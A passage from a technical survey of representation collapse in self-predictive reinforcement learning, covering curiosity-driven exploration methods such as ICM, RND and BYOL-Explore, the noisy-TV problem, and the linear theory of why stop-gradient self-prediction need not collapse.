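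The analogy fails because the stop-gradient has different effects in TD learning and latent self-prediction. In the two-state example with zero rewards, a latent wx and a value head fixed at 1, the prediction is wx and the average target is 0.99 × 0.8wx, or 0.792wx. TD learning therefore shrinks w towards zero despite the stop-gradient, and zero is the correct value. In latent self-prediction, the predictor p = 0.8 accounts for the difference between the current latent and the average next one, so w doesn't change when a stop-gradient is used.

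Value learning and latent self-prediction also differ in their targets. A latent target encodes an observation that the agent recorded, so latent self-prediction has no direct counterpart to the unseen next actions in the DR3 analysis. Value learning can replace its bootstrapped target with a recorded return, which eliminated rank collapse in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. Latent self-prediction has no such substitute because the environment does not supply a true latent, so removing the bootstrapping means predicting something else, such as pixels or rewards.

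## Curiosity rewards computed from latent prediction error

Researchers sometimes reward agents for prediction errors, to help them explore environments that otherwise rarely reward them. These rewards are known as curiosity or intrinsic rewards. When an agent earns them, collapse can change which data it collects, as well as damaging what it learns from that data. The reward can fail by vanishing because the encoder has collapsed, or by staying high indefinitely around something random.

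### How prediction error becomes a reward

The agent trains on the sum of two rewards, r = r_ext + λ·r_int. The extrinsic reward r_ext comes from the environment. The agent computes the intrinsic reward r_int itself, and λ sets its weight. In the simplest latent version, r_int is the self-prediction loss on the latest transition:

r_int = ‖g(f(o), a) − f(o′)‖²

A curiosity reward based on latent prediction error tends to be higher in unfamiliar places, because the model predicts poorly where the agent has little experience. As the model trains on data from those places, its error there falls and other places become more rewarding. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces the idea to a 1991 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber.

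The policy is therefore trained to increase the same error that the world model is trained to reduce. The model can reduce this error by learning how the environment works, but also by discarding whatever is hard to predict.

The encoder also determines what counts as novel. If two rooms differ only in the colour of a door and the latent omits colour, a first visit to the second room gives no more reward than another visit to the first. But if the latent keeps every detail, the agent can keep getting rewarded for observing unpredictable things that don't matter to it. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, where a model that predicts pixels will always make errors.

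### Inverse dynamics and other features

Pathak and colleagues wanted features that represent only what the agent controls and what can affect it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) trains the encoder f on inverse dynamics, using a network that predicts the action taken between o and o′ from f(o) and f(o′). A forward model predicts f(o′) from f(o) and the action, and its squared error provides the reward. The inverse loss is a grounded loss, so it penalises a constant encoder.

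ICM was tested in a nine-room maze in the game Doom, where the only reward was for reaching a goal. From a start 270 steps away, ICM and a version that predicted pixels both learned the task, while the same agent without curiosity failed. From 350 steps away, only ICM ever succeeded, in two of three runs. When white noise filled 40% of the image in the 270-step task, ICM still achieved a perfect score, but the pixel version did much worse.

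Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, compared feature spaces across a much wider range of environments, 54 in all, mostly with no extrinsic reward. They argued that good features are compact, contain sufficient information and stay stable during training. None of their four candidates clearly meets all three criteria:

- Pixels contain all the information and never change, but they are not compact.
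- Random features come from an untrained, frozen network. They are stable but may omit something important.
- VAE features are compact and retain most of the information, including irrelevant detail, but they change during training.
- Inverse-dynamics features are compact but also change, and they may omit things the agent cannot immediately affect.

Pixel prediction did badly in every environment. Agents with inverse-dynamics features collected more game reward than random play in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for random features. Inverse-dynamics features did better than random features in 55% of the games. The small difference suggests that a frozen random encoder preserves enough information for many Atari games. On Super Mario Bros., both kinds of features helped an agent move to a new level that looked similar, but only inverse-dynamics features helped when the colour scheme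 changed from day to night.

Inverse dynamics can also be a weak training signal. In *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Ermolov and Sebe (2020) trained an inverse dynamics encoder on random play in Montezuma's Revenge. It predicted the action correctly about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Their method instead trains an encoder to give nearby frames similar latents, which an encoder with constant output would do perfectly. They prevent this by whitening each batch of latents, so that every dimension has a variance of 1 and no two dimensions are correlated.

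### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) does not learn its target. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) give two networks the same observation. The target network has fixed random weights, and the predictor learns to reproduce the target network's output. The intrinsic reward is the squared difference between the two outputs. RND does not predict the future, so it needs no model of how actions change the environment.

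"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (RND) lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, a random target, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and failed optimisation. Only a lack of data indicates novelty. RND avoids randomness in the target because its target network always gives the same output for the same observation. It also avoids an inadequate model if the predictor is at least as expressive as the target network.

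The target's weights are frozen, so it cannot collapse during training, but it also cannot adapt to the scale of the observations. Burda and colleagues warn that if the scale is unsuitable, the target's outputs may hardly vary, which would make them almost uninformative from the start. They therefore subtract a running mean from each observation dimension and divide by its running standard deviation.

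The predictor could also learn to match the target on observations it has never seen, which would remove the reward for novelty. This did not happen in a test on handwritten digits, where the error on a rarely seen digit fell only as the predictor trained on more examples of it. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) nevertheless lists the gradual disappearance of the reward as one of RND's two serious drawbacks, the other being its dependence on a suitable initial network.

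In Montezuma's Revenge, RND agents found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms without any extrinsic reward. With the extrinsic reward added, the best agent often found 22.

### How collapse can stop exploration

When the encoder is learned, collapse can stop exploration in four steps:

1. The encoder gives more and more observations nearly the same latent.
2. The next latent becomes easy to predict everywhere, so the error falls for new observations as well as familiar ones.
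3. The intrinsic reward vanishes, and the policy no longer has a reason to seek out new states.
4. The agent collects less varied data, with fewer examples that could teach the encoder to tell states apart again.

More varied data alone would not repair the encoder, because a constant latent already minimises the prediction loss. Another loss has to penalise the constant solution, and that loss may also depend on exploration. Extrinsic rewards can help only once the agent has found some, and researchers use curiosity where such rewards are rare. An inverse-dynamics loss needs varied actions, because if the policy settles on a single action, a model can predict it perfectly even from a constant latent.

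Partial collapse can reinforce itself in the same way. If the latent omits whether a door is locked, unlocking it earns no intrinsic reward, so the agent may rarely collect data about what lies behind it.

Pathak and colleagues saw the third step without any sign of collapse. They trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then continued training it on the third level, using only the curiosity reward. The agent could not get past a difficult point, and everything before it had become predictable. With almost no reward left, the policy deteriorated during the extra training, and its average distance fell from 319 to 98.

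A vanishing reward can also mean that the agent has finished exploring. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with an RND agent in a small maze. The agent reached every part of the maze, but its performance dropped suddenly after about 400,000 training steps because nothing was new any more. Distinguishing this from collapse would require examining the latents, for example by measuring their variance on a fixed set of varied observations.

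### How reward normalisation can hide the problem

The scale of prediction errors differs between environments and changes during training. In both 2018 studies, Burda and colleagues therefore divide the intrinsic reward by a running standard deviation estimated from discounted sums of rewards. This keeps the scale steady, but it can hide the effects of collapse.

Suppose differences in novelty give the raw reward a standard deviation of 0.3, and random fluctuations in the predictor add noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the latents shrink by a factor of 100, squared errors shrink by a factor of 10,000, and the novelty signal's standard deviation falls to 0.00003. If the noise stays the same, novelty then explains only about 0.1% of the variance in the reward, and the policy learns almost entirely from noise. A plot of the normalised reward would not show the change, because dividing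 the raw reward by its standard deviation gives a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

Normalisation would have restored the original reward if the noise had shrunk as much as the signal, so it can correct a change of scale but cannot recover lost information. Recording the raw error and the divisor would show the fall, although both also fall when the model learns successfully.

### BYOL-Explore

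Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, train the encoder and the world model on a single latent prediction loss and use the same loss as the intrinsic reward. Neither inverse dynamics nor reconstruction grounds the encoder. The method works as follows:

1. The encoder maps each observation to a vector f(oₜ). A closed-loop recurrent network combines it with the previous action and its own previous state: bₜ = h_c(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, f(oₜ)). The result summarises the history.
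2. An open-loop recurrent network starts from bₜ and receives only the actions that follow: bₜ,ₖ = h_o(bₜ,ₖ₋₁, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁). It gets no further observations.
3. A predictor g turns each bₜ,ₖ into a prediction of the encoded observation k steps ahead.
4. A target encoder encodes the observation that actually followed. As in SPR, no gradient flows through it and its weights are an EMA of the online encoder's, here with a rate of α = 0.99.
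5. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the target after both have been scaled to length 1. This equals 2 − 2cos, where cos is their cosine similarity, so it lies between 0 and 4.

The intrinsic reward for reaching an observation is the total loss across all predictions of it made at different earlier times. On Atari, the method predicts up to eight steps ahead, so up to eight losses contribute. The reward is large when the observation was hard to predict even from recent history.

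Guo and colleagues divide this sum ℓ by an EMA estimate of its standard deviation, σ. They then subtract the running mean μ of the normalised rewards and set negative results to zero:

r_int = max(ℓ/σ − μ, 0)

This clipping step makes the agent concentrate on the least predictable transitions first.

As in SPR, shrinking the latents does not reduce the cosine loss, but the reward would still vanish if all the latents pointed in the same direction. If slight fluctuations remained, normalisation could amplify them. For Gaussian fluctuations with a standard deviation of 1 after normalisation, the clipped reward would average about 0.40, although it would contain no information about novelty. The constant 10⁻⁸ in the formula for σ keeps σ at or above 0.0001, which limits the amplification. However, on the 3D tasks described below, the agent normalises the intrinsic reward again during policy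 training, which could amplify the fluctuations further.

The developers' explanation of why the encoder learns anything is similar to the one PBL's developers gave. They say that predicting the targets, which are initially random, requires information about the environment. The EMA then passes that information to the target encoder, which provides better targets.

### Results and ablations

Guo and colleagues tested BYOL-Explore on ten Atari games that are especially hard to explore and on DM-HARD-8, a set of eight first-person 3D tasks. In each task, the agent must handle objects in the right order to reach an apple, the only source of reward. Object shapes, colours and positions change in every episode. One agent learned all eight tasks together.

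The table shows average scores as a percentage of human performance, with each game or task capped at 100%. All versions except the last combine intrinsic and extrinsic rewards.

| Version | Atari score | Atari games above human level | DM-HARD-8 score | DM-HARD-8 tasks above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL-Explore | 93.6% | 8 | 69.9% | 4 |
| No clipping | 92.7% | 8 | 65.5% | 4 |
| Predicts one step ahead | 97.5% | 9 | 50.6% | 1 |
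| Separate networks for policy and world model | 80.8% | 7 | not run | not run |
| Fixed random targets | 6.8% | 0 | 19.9% | 1 |
| RND | 78.3% | 6 | 14.4% | 1 |
| ICM | 57.4% | 4 | 12.4% | 0 |
| Extrinsic reward only | 63.4% | 5 | 7.1% | 0 |

Predicting one step ahead did slightly better than the full method on Atari by this measure, but its median uncapped score was lower, at about 200% of human performance compared with 332% for the full method. On DM-HARD-8, where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, longer prediction horizons steadily improved results up to 16 steps. A one-step agent trained on longer sequences exceeded human performance in all ten Atari games.

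BYOL-Explore did well on five of the eight DM-HARD-8 tasks, which earlier agents could solve only with human demonstrations. It never earned a reward on a task that requires remembering earlier cues. RND and the version of BYOL-Explore with fixed targets got the maximum score on a task that mainly requires moving around, but did much worse on tasks that involve handling objects. Guo and colleagues suggest that predicting random features encourages agents to visit new places rather than manipulate objects.

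Fixed random targets cannot collapse, so their poor results show that preventing collapse is not enough for good exploration. The developers conclude that learned targets are vital. But RND also uses a fixed random target and reached 78.3%, while the fixed-target version scored far below the agent with no intrinsic reward on Atari, so something else probably contributed. The policy shares its encoder and recurrent network with the world model, and training them to predict poor random features may have damaged the policy.

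The ablations don't show whether BYOL-Explore needs a slow target. The fixed-target version sets α to 1, so the target never changes. None of the four main ablations sets α to 0, which would remove the delay. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues vary α on DM-HARD-8. They get the best results at 0.99 and describe the method as "fairly robust" to α, but draw no conclusion about removing the delay. SPR worked without a delay, but its encoder also learned from game rewards.

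Some evidence suggests that the encoder did not collapse completely. With no extrinsic reward, BYOL-Explore found more than 20 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 17 in the best published RND result, so the reward must have remained informative for much of training. Jarrett and colleagues also report a variance of about 0.4 for the target vectors of a modified BYOL-Explore in the same game. For vectors of length 1, a total variance of 0.4 implies an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, well below the value of 1 that complete collapse would produce.

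Neither result rules out dimensional or selective collapse. The table's scores would not reveal late collapse either, because they are the best performance reached at any point in training.

### Attraction to noise

An agent can also receive too much intrinsic reward from events that no model can predict. In the noisy-television problem, a television shows random images, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors can keep watching it indefinitely. More data does not help, because the randomness of the images keeps the error above zero.

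In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put such a television in a 3D maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning became much slower with both random and inverse-dynamics features, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal. ICM had worked despite white noise in Doom, but that noise did not depend on the agent's actions. When an action changes the screen, the screen helps identify the action, so inverse-dynamics training encourages the encoder to represent it.

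Self-prediction pushes the encoder to drop unpredictable details, so losing some information could make an agent more robust to noise. But BYOL-Explore's encoder did not drop enough in a maze test by Jarrett and colleagues. Random pixels covered the agent's view whenever it chose to do nothing, and it soon chose that action endlessly. This is further evidence that the encoder had not completely collapsed, since a constant encoder would have made the noise unrewarding.

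Their remedy, Curiosity in Hindsight, gives the predictor extra information about the random part of each outcome. Suppose an agent bets on six in a hidden dice roll and loses. It could not have predicted the loss, but it can infer afterwards that the die showed one to five. An agent that knows the rules can then explain the outcome exactly. The method has three parts:

- A generator receives the current state, the action and the next state, and produces a hindsight vector z.
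- A reconstructor predicts the next state from the current state, the action and z. Its error is one part of the intrinsic reward.
- A critic estimates how much z depends on the current state and action. This dependence adds to both the training loss and the intrinsic reward.

The method needs the critic because it has its own trivial solution, in which z copies the next state. The reconstruction error would then be zero everywhere, and the agent would get no reward for exploring. Penalising z's dependence on the current state and action discourages it from containing anything the model could have predicted. Jarrett and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently expressive networks, the reward is zero at the optimum even in a random environment.

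BYOL-Hindsight adds the method to BYOL-Explore. It explored the maze equally well with and without on-demand noise. RND's exploration also got much worse with the noise, because its predictor keeps making errors on varied random images for a long time.

The researchers then made Atari games less predictable with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. In Montezuma's Revenge without extrinsic rewards, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost immediately, while BYOL-Hindsight explored most of the rooms. The two performed equally well without sticky actions. BYOL-Explore's original results therefore depend partly on nearly deterministic environments, as its developers acknowledge.

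### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still treats noise as an unsolved problem. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that an intrinsic reward should separate randomness in the environment from uncertainty due to limited data, and should fade once the agent has learned the environment. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies RND by drawing its targets from a normal distribution, partly to make the reward's size more consistent.

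Another approach, which Schmidhuber also proposed in 1991, rewards improvement in prediction rather than prediction error. Noise then yields little reward because the model cannot learn to predict it. *World Discovery Models* (2019) describes training with such rewards as fundamentally harder than training with prediction error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also monitors learning progress, and *Curiosity-Critic* rewards cumulative improvement in the world model.

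These rewards could be misleading if an agent computes them in a collapsing latent space. In the two-state example, an agent rewarded for reducing the loss would have been rewarded for the collapse. Measuring improvement on observations or fixed features avoids this.

*What You Think is What You See* (2026) reports a related failure in agents built on vision-language models. The agents receive a curiosity reward based on the error of a small projector network, which can learn trivial mappings early in training. The reward then disappears before the agents have explored enough, a problem the paper calls "curiosity drain". To counter this, the method reinitialises the projector during training.

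Grounded losses remain useful in this setting. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* combined 24 intrinsic objectives with different ways of training a world model. Curiosity with observation reconstruction gave the strongest overall results, although the best combination varied between experiments. *Sensorimotor World Models* uses an inverse dynamics loss, also used in ICM, to prevent collapse in a joint-embedding world model.

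## The 2022 theory of why self-prediction need not collapse

BYOL-Explore's developers had only an informal explanation of why its encoder did not collapse. In 2022, Tang and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation using a simple linear model in which the target has a stop-gradient and the predictor is always optimal. In this model, training cannot shrink the latents or reduce the number of dimensions they use, but it can still discard information.

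### The linear model

The environment has n states, no rewards and one fixed policy. The entry Pᵢⱼ of the transition matrix P is the probability of moving from state i to state j. The encoder is a lookup table Φ with n rows and k columns. Row i is the latent of state i, so training can change each state's latent separately. The predictor is a k × k matrix B, and it does not receive the action. With sg marking the stop-gradient, the loss is

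L = E‖φ(s)B − sg(φ(s′))‖²

Training alternates between two steps:

1. Find the B that minimises L for the current Φ, which is an ordinary least-squares problem.
2. Take a small gradient step on Φ, treating the target as a constant.

The theory uses the limit of infinitely small steps, in which Φ changes continuously. Tang and colleagues justify assuming an optimal predictor by noting that the predictor is usually a smaller network than the encoder, so it can learn faster. Earlier work on images had also found that near-optimal predictors were important.

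### Why the spread stays constant

Let D be the diagonal matrix of state frequencies. The average target for each state is the corresponding row of PΦ, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the predictions ΦB is

G = 2D(ΦB − PΦ)

The proof follows the same steps as the one for value learning:

1. B is optimal, so the gradient of the loss with respect to B is zero. This gradient is ΦᵀG, so ΦᵀG = 0.
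2. The target is a constant, so Φ affects the loss only through the prediction. Gradient descent therefore gives dΦ/dt = −GBᵀ.
3. Multiplying by Φᵀ gives Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = −ΦᵀGBᵀ = 0. The rate of change of ΦᵀΦ is this matrix plus its transpose, so it is zero too.

The diagonal entries of ΦᵀΦ are the squared lengths of Φ's columns, and the other entries measure how much the columns overlap. Training can rotate the columns together, but their lengths and the angles between them stay the same. Without the stop-gradient, step 2 would have an extra term for the target, and the argument would fail. The result also holds for absolute error and for a slightly modified version of SPR's cosine loss.

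Under the theorem, the encoder keeps whatever spread it starts with, so training does not correct a poor initialization. Two columns that start identical remain identical, and an encoder that starts with rank 3 keeps rank 3.

The proof also doesn't depend on where the target comes from. ΦᵀΦ would stay constant even if the encoder were learning to predict random numbers, so a constant ΦᵀΦ is no evidence that the latents contain anything useful.

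### The two-state chain with a stop-gradient

In the two-state example, x flips sign with probability 0.1, the latent is wx and the prediction is pwx. With a stop-gradient on the target, the gradient with respect to w is

2E[(pwx − wx′)px] = 2pw(p − 0.8)

The table shows the factor by which one gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies w.

| Predictor p | With stop-gradient | Without stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|
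| 0.6 | 1.024 | 0.920 |
| 0.8 (optimal) | 1 | 0.928 |
| 0.9 | 0.982 | 0.926 |

With the optimal predictor, the stop-gradient completely removes the pull towards zero. The encoder enlarges w to compensate if p is too small, and shrinks w if p is too large.

A slow predictor can therefore still cause collapse. Suppose p also learns by gradient descent, with a learning rate m times the encoder's. Then w² − p²/m stays constant for small steps. Starting from w = 0.8 and p = 1.2 with equal learning rates, w falls to zero before p can reach 0.8. If the predictor learns ten times as fast, w settles at about 0.75. This may be one reason Hauri and Zenke's decoder-free Dreamer used a higher learning rate for its predictor.

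Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also changes the result. If only the encoder had weight decay and the predictor stayed optimal, ΦᵀΦ would shrink exponentially. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) studies linear models with weight decay on both the encoder and the predictor. It proves that training without a stop-gradient or EMA target always leads to collapse. With either one, training also has non-collapsed equilibria, which are generally stable, so a model that starts near one stays there. In the paper's simulations with one-dimensional inputs, training usually converged, but sometimes to the trivial solution.

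Both outcomes can occur in the two-state chain. If the loss is half the squared error plus 0.05(w² + p²), training has one stable solution at w = p = 0.645 and another at w = p = 0. At the nonzero solution, weight decay keeps p below 0.8, so the squared-error term pushes w up and offsets its decay. If w and p start equal, training reaches this solution when they start above 0.155 and collapses when they start below it.

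*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) supports the role of the stop-gradient in a different setting, classification. In its solvable model, a stop-gradient and a shared projection head allow solutions in which the classes stay separate. A linear teacher-student model behaved similarly.

### Which features training favours

Tang and colleagues also asked which features the encoder learns while its spread stays fixed. For this they made three further assumptions:

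- The columns of Φ start perpendicular and with length 1, so ΦᵀΦ is the identity matrix I.
- All states are equally frequent.
- P is symmetric, so moving from state i to state j is as likely as moving from j to i.

The optimal predictor is then B = ΦᵀPΦ and, up to a constant factor,

dΦ/dt = (I − ΦΦᵀ)PΦBᵀ

The matrix I − ΦΦᵀ is a projection that removes any part of the update lying within the space the columns already span. The researchers define the trace objective as the sum of the squared entries of B:

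f(Φ) = Tr(BᵀB)

P and B are symmetric, so df/dt = 4Tr((PΦBᵀ)ᵀ(dΦ/dt)). Since I − ΦΦᵀ is a projection, this equals four times the sum of the squared entries of dΦ/dt. The trace objective therefore rises until Φ stops changing.

Under these assumptions, the prediction loss is (k − f)/n. Raising f is therefore the same as lowering the prediction error without shrinking the latents, and training favours the most predictable features.

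These features are eigenvectors of P. If Pu = λu, then u assigns each state a number whose expected value at the next step is λ times its current value. When the columns of Φ are k eigenvectors, f is the sum of their squared eigenvalues, so f is largest when they have the k eigenvalues furthest from zero. Tang and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance. They proved that training never decreases f, but not that it always reaches the maximum.

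Predictability and usefulness can differ. Take the earlier example in which x flips with probability 0.1, an independent y flips with probability 0.01, and the task needs x. The four combined states have these eigenvectors:

| Feature | Eigenvalue | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| y | 0.98 | 0.960 |
| x | 0.8 | 0.640 |
| The product xy | 0.784 | 0.615 |

With two latent dimensions, training from almost any starting point ends with a representation that retains the constant and y but discards x completely, even though ΦᵀΦ never changes. The non-collapse theorem does not rule out this selective collapse. With a third dimension, the representation would also retain x.

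Predicting several steps ahead strengthens the preference for slowly changing features. Tang and colleagues note that predicting n steps ahead replaces P with Pⁿ. With n = 5, x's contribution falls from 0.640 to 0.107, while y's falls only from 0.960 to 0.817.

### When the best solution is a constant

The constant feature has eigenvalue 1 in every environment because its value never changes. So with a one-dimensional latent, the trace objective is highest when all states have the same latent, which is complete collapse. This is consistent with the theorem because ΦᵀΦ does not subtract the mean, so a nonzero constant column has a positive length.

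The encoder wx could not produce a constant, but a lookup table can. For a two-state chain, write the latent column as αu₁ + βu₂, with α² + β² = 1. Here u₁ = (1, 1)/√2 gives both states the same latent, and u₂ = (1, −1)/√2 gives them opposite latents. If u₂ has eigenvalue λ, the optimal predictor is p = α² + λβ², the trace objective is p², and

d(α²)/dt = 2(1 − λ)α²β²p

With a flip probability of 0.1, λ is 0.8 and p is always positive. Any start that contains even a little of u₁ therefore ends with α² = 1, where the two states are indistinguishable.

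A larger latent loses a smaller share of its directions, because only one direction can become constant when the columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The other k − 1 keep their full variance, so a 50-dimensional latent would lose at most one direction in this way.

Tang and colleagues discuss a chain in which the state changes with probability 0.9. Its transition matrix has rows (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), and the eigenvalues are 1 for u₁ and −0.8 for u₂. The optimal predictor is p = α² − 0.8β². Training stops at either eigenvector, and also wherever p is zero:

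| Latent column | α² | p | Trace objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±u₁ (both states share a latent) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four mixtures of u₁ and u₂ | 4/9 | 0 | 0 |
| ±u₂ (the states have opposite latents) | 0 | −0.8 | 0.64 |

The 2022 preprint states that training which starts near u₂ converges to one of the four mixtures. The version published in 2023 repeats this in an appendix. It cannot be right, because the trace objective would fall from about 0.64 to 0, and the paper's own theorem proves that it never falls. With λ = −0.8, the equation above becomes

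d(α²)/dt = 3.6α²β²p

At α² = 0.1, p is −0.62 and the rate is about −0.20, so α² falls towards zero and the latent approaches u₂. If α² is above 4/9, p is positive and the latent approaches u₁. The mixtures therefore repel nearby latents, and both eigenvectors attract them. Both versions of the paper also swap the values of α and β at the mixtures, which gives p = 0.2 instead of 0.

These errors do not affect the theorems, and the paper's broader point still holds, since training may never reach the top eigenvector. In this chain, not reaching it can help, because u₂ is the only eigenvector that distinguishes the states. From a random starting direction, training ends at u₂ about 46% of the time.

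*A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024) left open whether solutions below the maximum can be stable. The solution at u₂ is below the maximum and stable.

### Simulations and ablations

Tang and colleagues tested the non-collapse result on 100 randomly generated environments, mostly with 20 states and two latent dimensions. The two columns of Φ started perpendicular, so their cosine similarity should have stayed close to zero. It did with a stop-gradient and an optimal predictor, but it rose when the gradient also flowed through the target or when the researchers added random noise to the optimal predictor at each step.

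More noise raised the cosine similarity, but it stayed below 0.1 over the plotted range, so the columns were still far from parallel. Cosine similarity would also not detect the shrinking seen in the two-state chain. The ablations therefore support the theory's account of what preserves the angles, but they do not show complete collapse.

Larger learning rates also made the columns more similar, which the researchers describe as partial collapse. With a step size ε and an optimal predictor, one update changes ΦᵀΦ to

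ΦᵀΦ + ε²BGᵀGBᵀ

The added term can increase the encoder's spread in any direction but never reduce it. The columns become more alike because the spread grows faster in some directions than in others.

The researchers also varied the target network. When the target never changed, the trace objective improved much less and sometimes fell. With a slowly updated target, training proceeded much as it did without a delay.

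### Predicting forwards and backwards in time

Most environments are not symmetric. A dropped cup breaks, but the pieces do not reassemble. Without symmetry, the trace objective can fall during training. It still rose substantially in most of the random asymmetric environments that Tang and colleagues simulated, though not always to its maximum. They also constructed a three-state environment in which it barely improved:

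| From state | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

States 1 and 2 lead to the same places, so a representation based on what happens next would group them. A representation based on what came before would instead group states 2 and 3, which are reached from the same places. A single representation has to trade one grouping off against the other.

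The researchers' solution, bidirectional self-prediction, learns two representations, Φ and Φ̃, each with its own predictor:

- The forward loss uses the current state's latent in Φ to predict the next state's latent in Φ̃.
- The backward loss uses the next state's latent in Φ̃ to predict the current state's latent in Φ.

Both targets have a stop-gradient. The proof above applies to each loss, so ΦᵀΦ and Φ̃ᵀΦ̃ both stay constant. The new trace objective is the sum of the squared entries of ΦᵀPΦ̃, and the top k pairs of singular vectors of P maximize it. This objective never falls, even if P is not symmetric, as long as each column of P sums to 1. This means that if all states are equally frequent before a transition, they remain so afterward. In the three-state environment, the bidirectional objective improved steadily.

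To test this with neural networks, Tang and colleagues started from BYOL-RL, which uses BYOL-Explore's latent prediction without its curiosity reward. They added a backward loss that predicts earlier observations from later ones, and gave it the same weight as the forward loss. PBL also has a reverse prediction, but it stays within one time step. They trained a single agent on all 30 DMLab-30 tasks together, with three runs per method.

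The forward loss alone improved scores on most tasks compared with an agent without latent prediction. Adding the backward loss made little difference overall, raising human-normalised scores by up to 0.4 on some tasks but lowering them on others. These agents also learned from reward, and the comparison used their scores, so it provides no direct evidence about collapse.

### How far the assumptions hold

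The two main results depend on different assumptions:

| Assumption | Needed for constant ΦᵀΦ? | Needed for the trace objective to rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient and optimal predictor | yes | yes |
| Lookup-table encoder | yes | yes |
| Perpendicular columns of length 1 at the start | no | yes |
| Equally frequent states | no | yes |
| Symmetric transitions | no | yes |
| Fixed policy | no | yes |

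Ni and colleagues extended the non-collapse theorem to linear encoders of recent observations and actions, with action-conditioned predictors and EMA targets. In two small control problems, the columns of the encoder's weight matrix stayed close to perpendicular with a stop-gradient on the target, but not when gradients flowed through it.

The theorem constrains the encoder's weights, but the spread of the latents also depends on the inputs. Suppose the inputs are x and 0.1y, with x and y as before, and the latent is ax + 0.1cy. Training keeps a² + c² at 1, but because y is more predictable, a falls to 0 and c rises to 1 unless c starts at exactly 0. If a starts close to 1, the variance of the latent falls from about 1 to 0.01. Rescaling the inputs to equal variance would prevent this shrinking, but the latent would still lose x.

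Neither theorem covers nonlinear networks. Ni and colleagues measured the rank of such networks on 20 MiniGrid tasks, in which agents see only part of a small grid world and rarely receive rewards. On average, EMA targets preserved rank, plain stop-gradients lowered it, and letting gradients flow through the target lowered it further. Their theorem treats EMA targets and plain stop-gradients alike, so it does not explain the difference between them.

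Ponce and colleagues found another gap between theory and practice when they trained video models with a stop-gradient or an EMA target. Neither method appeared to converge in 300,000 iterations, although classification accuracy improved for part of the training. They also proved that, as Maes and colleagues noted, neither method minimises a well-defined function in general. The trace objective exists only under special assumptions.

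Randomly initialized columns are nearly perpendicular when there are many more states than latent dimensions. The typical cosine similarity between two of them is about 1/√n for n states, or 0.01 for 10,000 states. Khetarpal and colleagues consider the assumption that the columns start out perpendicular relatively reasonable for neural networks too, depending on the inputs.

Agents visit some states far more often than others. ΦᵀΦ is still constant, but it gives every state equal weight, so the latents can become less varied on the states the agent usually visits if they become more varied on rare ones. Khetarpal and colleagues tried to remove the assumption of equal state frequencies from the spectral results but found that doing so would take considerable work.

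The non-collapse proof applies at each instant, so the policy need not be fixed if the predictor adapts immediately. The favoured features do change with the policy, because the transition matrix P depends on it. When Khetarpal and colleagues perturbed the policy in small random environments, the learned feature space moved by an average distance of only 0.03 to 0.04, where 0 means no change. Over a full training run, a policy can change much more than it did in these experiments.

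The model also averages over the policy's actions, whereas most practical predictors take the action as input. If two actions change a feature predictably but in opposite directions, averaging over them may hide that feature.

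## What action-conditioned and anchored self-prediction retains

Since 2024, researchers have extended the fixed-policy theory to bring it closer to practice, either by making the prediction depend on the action or by anchoring the latent to the environment with something such as a value or a label. Both extensions change which features the latent retains.

### One predictor per action

Khetarpal and colleagues kept the linear model from 2022 but gave each action a its own predictor matrix Bₐ. They call the resulting loss BYOL-AC, and they call the earlier loss, which averages over actions, BYOL-Π:

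L_AC = E‖φ(s)Bₐ − sg(φ(s′))‖²

The non-collapse proof carries over. Each Bₐ is optimal for the transitions that follow its action, so the relevant gradient terms vanish action by action and ΦᵀΦ stays constant. The trace objective becomes an average over actions:

f_AC(Φ) = meanₐ Tr(BₐᵀBₐ), where Bₐ = ΦᵀPₐΦ

Here Pₐ is the transition matrix for action a. If all actions share the same eigenvectors, each feature has one eigenvalue λₐ per action. BYOL-Π scores a feature by the square of its mean eigenvalue, while BYOL-AC scores it by the mean of the squares. The two scores differ by a variance:

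mean(λₐ²) = (mean λₐ)² + Var(λₐ)

Suppose an agent chooses at random between two actions, "keep" and "flip". Features A and B are each either +1 or −1. A stays the same with probability 0.95 after "keep" and reverses with probability 0.95 after "flip", so its eigenvalue is 0.9 for "keep" and −0.9 for "flip". B stays the same with probability 0.75 after either action, so its eigenvalue is 0.5 for both.

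| Feature | Keep | Flip | BYOL-Π score | Variance | BYOL-AC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
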